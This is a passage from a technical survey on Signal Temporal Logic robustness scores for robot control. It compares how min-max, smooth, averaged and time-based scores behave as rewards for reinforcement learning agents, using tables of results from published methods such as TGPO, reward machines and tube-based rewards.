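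This conflicts with their claim that all the scores they compare are sound, which they define to mean that a score of zero or more implies the run meets the requirement. A4 and A6 are counterexamples. "Eventually" is affected even more. At the last step of E4 and E5 there is nothing left to count, so both score 0, and so does every other run that misses an "eventually" covering the whole run. A planner that penalises only negative scores would therefore not penalise missing the goal. Treating zero as inconclusive, as Rodionova and colleagues do, removes the contradiction but leaves these runs without a useful score. Space-left-time robustness avoids the problem because it includes the margin.

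Time robustness gives E4 and E5 only −1, even with the current step counted. The runs end before the robot reaches the goal, so the score cannot measure how late it would have arrived. An engineer who wants the score to reflect a late arrival has to simulate beyond the deadline.

### When a score is also a safety margin

*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a score reverse-sound if a negative value implies a negative exact score. Log-sum-exp is neither sound nor reverse-sound, and it gives A1 a score of −0.061 even though every margin is 0.1. Doubling every margin to 0.2 would raise the score to 0.039, changing its sign. A scale-invariant score would double instead, so this result contradicts Dhonthi and colleagues, who list log-sum-exp as scale-invariant.

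The size of a score is a guaranteed margin only if the score has the correct sign and changes no faster than the margins do. Min-max robustness meets the second condition, and its perturbation guarantee depends on it. The condition is a form of what *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) calls Lipschitz continuity.

The plain mean never changes faster than the margins, but it is positive for A4, which violates the specification. AGM has the correct sign, but its score for A2 is 0.63, while the true margin is 0.1.

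The positive cumulative score has the correct sign, but over five steps it can change five times as fast as the margins. Dividing it by five gives a valid bound, which for E3 is 0.18, the same as the AGM score and below the true margin of 0.3. The positive score of averaged "eventually" is a valid bound without correction. Its value of 0.12 for E2 is very cautious, since the robot could lose almost 0.6 of its margin and still reach the goal.

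### The scores side by side

The last column of the table covers only runs that meet their requirement. "Reliable" does not cover scores of exactly zero. The entries for the plain mean and the Gilpin measure assume that "not" applies only to single conditions.

| Score | What it rewards | What a learner can neglect | Is the sign reliable? | Does the size bound the tolerable disturbance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
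| Min-max | The worst step under "always", the best under "eventually" | All other steps, and subformulas that do not set the score | Yes | Yes |
| Log-sum-exp | The critical step and steps nearly tied with it | Steps far from the critical one, at high β | No | Only after subtracting the approximation error |
| Gilpin measure | Much the same as log-sum-exp | Steps far from the critical one, at high sharpness | Only if positive | Yes, if positive |
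| Generalised mean | High margins throughout, and progress on every violated part of an "and" | A narrow moment, unless it is extremely narrow | Yes | Only for "or" and "eventually" |
| Averaged operators (AvSTL) | Early success, or holding a condition for longer | Staying after arrival, and late dips under averaged "always" | Only the positive score of "eventually" and the negative score of "always" | Yes for averaged "eventually", no for averaged "always" |
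| Plain mean | High average clearance under "always" | Violations, unless constraints exclude them | Only if negative | No |
| Cumulative | Long and deep stays | Arrival time as such, and progress before success | Only a positive value of the positive score | Only after dividing by the number of steps added up |
| Integral predicate | The total over a window | When the total builds up within the window | Yes | Only after dividing by the length of the window |
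| AGM | Many good steps | Narrow moments, and brief violations during a search | Yes | Only for "or" and "eventually" |
| Additive rules | Every margin, with the most weight on low ones under "always" | A narrow moment in a long, very safe run | Yes, because ordinary logic sets the verdict | For "and" at one moment, but not for "or" or "eventually" |
| New operator | The worst part, and small gains in parts nearly tied with it | Parts far above the worst one | Yes | Approximately, and more closely as ν grows |
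| Time robustness | Long unbroken stretches | The size of the margin | Yes, if the count includes the current step | For time shifts in one direction only |
| Time robustness at a chosen margin c | Long unbroken stretches with a margin of at least c | Any margin beyond c | Only if positive, in formulas without "not" | Yes, for position errors below c together with time shifts |
| Set of admissible disturbance levels | Tolerance to position errors and delays together | Progress before success, since every violating run has an empty set | A non-empty set proves success | Yes, for both disturbances together |
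| Space-left-time | Violations that are both shallow and short | All but the worst condition | Yes | No |

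## Training reinforcement learning agents on these scores

An STL score is computed for a whole trajectory, but a reinforcement learning agent chooses one action at a time and receives a reward after each. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the return, which is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Standard algorithms also assume that the current state contains everything that matters for the next reward, but this doesn't hold for STL. If a robot must visit region A and then region B, the right move from a given position depends on whether it has already visited A. The agent therefore needs a memory as well as a step-by-step reward, and if a study changes both at once, it is hard to tell which one helped.

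### Paying at the end or at every step

The simplest reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the min-max score of the whole run. This is the right quantity to optimise, but masking still occurs. In the earlier obstacle example, the colliding run that gets nearer to the goal would still receive a higher reward than the safe run. The reward is also sparse, because the agent has only one score to learn from after hundreds of actions. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for only 0.7 percent as much as an immediate one.

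The alternative is a sliding window. At every step, a program computes the min-max score of the last few steps and gives it to the agent as the reward. The return is then a sum of many min-max scores, so many moments can affect it. In the earlier speeding example, once the peak has left the window, every further second over the limit lowers the return, though it would not change the score of the whole run.

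Windows reduce locality, but they can make masking worse. Suppose a robot must always keep clear of a wall and eventually reach a station, and the window covers the current step and the one before.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station margin, both runs | −7 | −6 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance margin, safe run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clearance margin, colliding run | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
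| Window reward, both runs | | −6 | −4 | 1 | 1 |

Both runs have an undiscounted return of −8, but their min-max scores over the whole run are 1 and −2. The robot collides while the station is still far away, so the station margin is the lowest in both windows that contain the collision. An agent rewarded at the end of the run would therefore learn to avoid this collision, while one rewarded for each window would not.

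The window also changes the requirement. The safe run reaches the station in time, but its return is negative because the windows require a visit every two steps.

### Early methods

Aksaray and co-authors proposed a different step reward in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016). Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the method and build on it in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The agent's state becomes the last τ states of the system, which is enough to score the inner formula φ. For "eventually φ", the score of the run is the largest score ρₜ that φ reaches at any step t. Log-sum-exp replaces this maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each step. Because the logarithm is an increasing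 function, the agent can maximise the sum itself, with each term serving as the reward for one step. With sharpness β, the reward at step t is exp(βρₜ) for "eventually φ" and −exp(−βρₜ) for "always φ". The method covers only formulas with one of these operators on the outside, and φ keeps its min-max score, so masking inside φ remains. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with τ.

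Dropping the logarithm does not change the ranking of single trajectories, but it matters when outcomes are random, because the agent then maximises the average of the exponentials. At β = 50, the value Wang and colleagues use, a step with a score of 1 gives 148 times the reward of a step with a score of 0.9. If each success lasts one step, a policy that reaches 1 in one run out of 100 and fails in the rest would therefore have a higher average reward than a policy that reaches 0.9 every time.

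*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) used a robustness score as the reward in place of a hand-written one. In 2019, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh proposed structured reward shaping. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) describes the score used in that method, bounded horizon nominal robustness, as an approximation that supplies rewards during the run.

### The same agent under five scores

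In *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and Saha used soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions, to train agents on sliding-window rewards from each of five scores. The agents controlled six simulated robots. The one-legged Hopper, for example, had to exceed a speed of 0.5 at some point in every 15 steps, while keeping its height above 0.7 and its tilt below 1.

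Four of the scores were min-max, AGM, log-sum-exp and the new operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas. The fifth was their own, called SSS (smoothened summation subtraction). For n scores with a gap δ between the highest and the lowest, its "and" is

( ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ·erf(μδ) ) / n

where erf is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 for positive inputs, and a further approximation makes δ smooth too. Singh and Saha gave up soundness deliberately, because a sound score can't be both idempotent and smooth. They argue that a reward needs to rank behaviour well and does not need the correct sign.

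At Singh and Saha's setting of μ = 0.3, SSS is close to a plain mean. Run A4 from the previous section, which violates its requirement at one step, scores 0.57 under SSS and 0.62 under the mean. For large parameters, SSS becomes the minimum only when it combines two terms, although Singh and Saha state the result without this restriction. For example, the SSS of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8 tends to 0.33, while the minimum is 0.1.

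The table gives the mean distance covered and, in brackets, the number of test runs out of 100 that met the safety conditions.

| Robot | Min-max | AGM | Log-sum-exp | New operator | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 406 | 112 | 471 | 542 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 12.7 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 14.0 (100) | 17.3 (100) |
| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 40.0 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 38.6 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
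| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.1 (0) | −0.1 (0) | −4.5 (94) | 18.7 (100) |
| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.8 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 0.1 (3) | 7.2 (99) |
| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 18.4 (100) | 2.3 (100) | 7.9 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

SSS produced the longest distance on every robot, and masking explains part of this. The Ant has to keep its height between 0.2 and 1, so its height margin can't exceed 0.4. Under min-max, its reward stops rising once its speed margin also reaches 0.4, at a speed of 0.6, whereas under SSS extra speed always raises the reward. However, the formula required a speed of only 0.2, so most of the gain goes beyond the requirement.

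Masking between conditions can't explain the HalfCheetah result, because that robot had only one condition: a speed above 0.1 at some point in every 10 steps. Min-max rewards only the peak speed in each window, while an average also rewards speed at the other steps, which suits a robot meant to travel far.

Singh and Saha also measured the average min-max score over the run. On four of the five robots with safety conditions, agents trained on min-max scored within 0.02 of those trained on SSS, and on the Walker they scored higher, 0.71 against 0.59. The Swimmer trained on min-max averaged 0.37 even though it drifted backwards. Its best forward speed in each window must have averaged at least 0.47, so it was probably rocking back and forth. The score was correct, but the agent had found a loophole in the formula. The safety count would not reveal this, since a robot that never moves can pass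 it.

The comparison also favours SSS because Singh and Saha chose its parameters after trials on the Hopper, while the other scores kept values from earlier papers. Log-sum-exp used β = 1, at which the score for an "always" over 21 steps can be wrong by up to 3, far more than the margins involved. The 100 test runs also don't measure how much the outcome varies between training runs. Without guidance, min-max was the most reliable score on the two-region robot task, so the ranking depends on the task.

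### Policies that tolerate delays

Wang and colleagues apply the exponential rewards to time robustness. One reward depends only on whether φ holds under every delay of up to d steps. The other uses the lowest min-max score of φ under those delays, so it also measures depth. They trained policies on small grids, where a robot had to reach a goal and stay for 2 steps (d = 2) or visit two cells at least once every 3 steps (d = 1). They evaluated each policy in 1000 simulated runs.

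| Task | Reward | Met the task | Met it with the required delay tolerance | Mean min-max score | Mean time robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | Delays only | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.99 | 8.8 |
| Reach the goal | Delays and depth | 95.7% | 95.0% | 1.27 | 8.2 |
| Patrol two cells | Delays only | 64.8% | 55.0% | 0.04 | −3.8 |
| Patrol two cells | Delays and depth | 65.7% | 56.8% | 0.08 | −3.6 |

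Wang and colleagues call the differences between the two rewards statistically insignificant, though the second reward led the robot to the centre of the goal region. They did not train an agent on ordinary min-max robustness, so the experiment doesn't measure how much delay tolerance the new rewards add.

The agent receives the second reward at every step, even before it succeeds. At β = 50, the reward for a step that misses the goal by 1 is only about 2 × 10⁻²², so in practice the reward is sparse and the agent still has to find the goal by chance.

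Wang and colleagues also claim that, as β grows, the best policy for the first reward approaches the policy most likely to succeed. This is not true in a random environment, because the reward counts successful steps. A policy that reaches the goal in half its runs and stays for 10 steps receives the large reward 5 times per run on average. A policy that always reaches the goal and stays for 4 steps receives it 4 times. A larger β raises both totals by the same factor, so the less reliable policy still scores higher. The reward acts like a cumulative score, which is consistent with the robot staying in the goal region until the end of the run, although the task required only 2 steps.

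### Fixing the times of the subgoals

Meng and colleagues argue that a useful step reward is hard to define mainly because STL leaves the timing open. For example, "eventually reach A and eventually reach B, both within 160 steps" doesn't specify the order or the exact times. Their method, temporal grounded policy optimization (TGPO), chooses a time for each subgoal, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B, which turns the task into a sequence of goals with fixed times.

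The agent receives these times as an input, along with the current step, a counter of completed subgoals and a flag for each thing it must avoid. The reward adds up several terms:

- half the margin of the current subgoal, at every step,
- 20 for each completed subgoal, and another 20 for completing them all without a violation,
- a penalty of between 1.5 and 3.5 for a broken avoidance condition, which the formula charges again at every later step,
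- the STL score of the whole run, at the last step.

Because the terms are added, a collision still affects the total when the goal is far away. The agent also learns to predict its return for any schedule, meaning any choice of times. During training, TGPO uses these predictions to focus on promising schedules, but it also tries some at random and reuses the best earlier ones. After training, it picks the schedule with the highest predicted return and runs the policy once.

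Meng and colleagues tested ten tasks on each of five simulated systems, with seven training runs per task. The baselines included agents trained on the STL score with a recurrent network as memory, the method of Aksaray and co-authors, an evolutionary search over policies, and gradient ascent on a differentiable STL score. Each baseline had ten attempts per starting point, and only the attempt with the highest STL score counted.

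TGPO still had the highest overall success rate, beating the best baseline by an average of 31.6 percent. On a simple point moving in the plane, it succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases, against 84.1 percent for the method of Aksaray and co-authors. The gap was much larger on a quadrotor (86.5 percent) and a four-legged robot (61.6 percent), where most baselines stayed below 10 percent.

A further test on the moving point removed parts of the method:

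| Memory | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and flags | STL score only | 11.7% |
| Step number and flags | STL score and avoidance penalty | 46.9% |
| Step number and flags | The above and payment per subgoal | 49.8% |
| Step number and flags | STL score, avoidance penalty and distance to subgoal | 84.6% |
| Step number only | Same as the row above | 47.5% |
| None | Same as the row above | 11.4% |
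| Full method | All terms | 89.0% |

This test gives the clearest evidence of what helps. Removing either memory or the rewards reduces the success rate to about 12 percent, so the two matter about equally. Among the rewards, the distance term adds the most, and its main effect is to make feedback denser. The avoidance penalty adds 35 points, some of which may come from unmasking, because the agent is penalized for a collision however far away the goal is. But the penalty also arrives earlier than the STL score, so the test does not separate the effect of unmasking from that of denser feedback.

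Results on longer tasks with the same system suggest that masking was not the main problem. As the horizon grew to 1000 steps, the reinforcement learning baselines got much worse, while the evolutionary search and gradient ascent still performed well. Those two methods also optimise an STL score of the whole trajectory, so the score alone did not prevent learning on these tasks. The reinforcement learning agents probably struggled with delayed rewards and long histories.

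TGPO does not handle "always, eventually" requirements, such as patrolling, or requirements that contain "or". Meng and colleagues tested it with up to five time variables. Their main comparison uses the success rate, which does not measure how much disturbance the successful runs could tolerate.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small state machine that runs alongside the environment. Events such as "the robot has picked up the key" move it from one state to another, and its current state determines the reward. The agent sees this state, so the machine also serves as a memory of past events.

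*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds the machine automatically from an STL formula. If the formula requires a robot to return to a region within a second of leaving it, each departure starts a clock. The machine keeps a list of running clocks and of the states each obligation might be in. The reward is proportional to the share of obligations in accepting states, which count towards satisfaction. An "and" splits this share equally between its parts, so improving one part can raise the reward while another still fails. To reward wider margins, the machine treats each condition as if noise affected its measurement, so a narrow pass counts as only partly true.

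They tested it on five simulated systems with one requirement about a position x. The position had to exceed 3 and later go below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit above 3 or below −3. The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), and received the STL score of the run so far at every step. They had either the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x or a recurrent network as memory.

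On the easier version, the agents with reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100 percent and beat the baselines on every system except Fetch, a robot arm. On the harder version, they reached optimal or nearly optimal rates, while the baselines performed much worse.

Masking could explain some of the baselines' trouble. Under min-max robustness, an agent that stays at x = 0 scores −3. If it moves to 3 and stops there, it still scores −3, because the second target is now further away. The score rises only after the agent turns round and passes 0 on the way to −3. The reward machine also gives no reward for reaching the first target, since that state is not accepting, but it records the visit, and the agent can learn that this recorded state leads to later rewards.

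Bozkurt and colleagues credit the machine's memory for its success, and two of their results support this. The baseline with 500 past values had access to the whole episode but still did poorly, so the raw history was not enough. A version of the machine that used only true or false, with no margins, had nearly the same satisfaction rate as the full version but usually lower STL scores. Margins therefore did little to raise the satisfaction rate and mainly made successful runs more robust. A baseline with the machine's memory and a min-max reward would show how much the reward matters.

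They measure robustness as the average STL score over 100 runs, with negative scores set to zero. The highest possible score is 1.5, because the best turning point is 4.5, halfway between the target at 3 and the limit at 6. Setting failures to zero keeps a few bad runs from dominating the average, but it hides how badly a policy fails.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee doesn't apply to tasks where the agent starts outside its first target, because the agent can't earn full reward from the first step, which a return of exactly 1 requires.

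Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, design the reward machine by hand and use short STL formulas as its events. They avoid using the score of a long formula as the reward at every step because the score partway through an episode is a poor predictor of whether the episode will succeed. On a 12-by-12 grid where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, their agents earned an average reward of 0.98 over five training runs, compared with 0.20 for PPO trained on the environment's own reward. Because that baseline had no reward for the key, no machine state and no STL, the result supports intermediate rewards and memory but is not evidence about masking.

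The cart-pole experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues shows that a reward machine can also lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. A cart had to balance a pole, visit region A and then move to region B. The designers set the reward at 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 per step and never left A. The researchers described this unwanted behaviour in STL and added a second machine that ends the episode once the cart has stayed on A's side for 300 steps in a row, beginning between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3000, whereas some of the runs without this rule had stayed at about 800.

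### Rewards from tubes and funnels

*Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a fragment of STL and replaces the formula with bounds on the robustness score. The bounds tighten over time, so the agent has to come closer to satisfying the condition as the deadline approaches. This provides a reward at each step without a stored history, but the bounds still apply to a single score, in which one condition can mask another.

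*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, bounds the system's state instead. A program first computes a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at time t is

k ( r(t) − |x(t) − c(t)| )

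where k is a positive constant. It is positive inside the tube, negative outside and highest at the centre. The agent needs only its current state and the time, because the tube already contains the schedule. For the same reason the tube removes some freedom. If a spacecraft may pass through either of two separate regions, the tube commits it to one of them. The definition of a valid tube also ignores how the system moves, so the agent may be unable to stay inside.

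For a box-shaped tube, the reward is a weighted sum of one margin per coordinate. With equal weights of 1, a robot that is 0.1 outside the box in one coordinate and 0.5 inside in another receives a reward of 0.4. The reward therefore doesn't penalise every departure from a box-shaped tube, although Jagabathula and colleagues describe it as doing so. Taking the minimum over the coordinates would give the reward the correct sign but reintroduce masking.

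Jagabathula and colleagues trained agents for a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft. Computing the tubes took about a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, when it had to stay in its first target region. They report that the cart still met the requirement and that some analytical controllers would have failed outright at that moment. But the guarantee applies only to trajectories that never leave the tube.

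The experiments with tube rewards have no reported satisfaction rates and no agent trained on min-max robustness. The comparison with other methods lists features, such as limits on the control input. The trained spacecraft controller respected those limits, while an earlier analytical controller exceeded them. The experiments show that agents can learn from tube rewards, but not that they learn better from them than from an STL score.

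### Denser feedback with the same objective

Most of these methods make feedback denser and change the objective at the same time. A designer could make feedback denser without changing what the agent optimises, by paying the change in the min-max score of the run so far. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score. The agent's memory would need to include the worst clearance and the best station margin up to now. For the two runs in the first table of this section, the rewards would be:

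| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe run | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Colliding run | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents receive a reward for each step towards the station, and the safe agent receives 3 more in total, which equals the difference between the final scores. Masking only delays the penalty here. The other agent collides at step 1, but the penalty appears at step 3, when the collision becomes the lowest term. If that agent never got close to the station, the penalty would never appear.

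This is a simple case of potential-based reward shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues plan to use STL for a similar purpose, and Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest designing robustness scores for reward shaping in general. Adding such an agent to the comparisons above, with the same memory as the other agents, would help distinguish the two explanations. If it matched TGPO or the reward machines, denser feedback would be enough to explain their advantage over end-of-run scores. If it did worse on tasks with several competing conditions, masking would be a likely cause.
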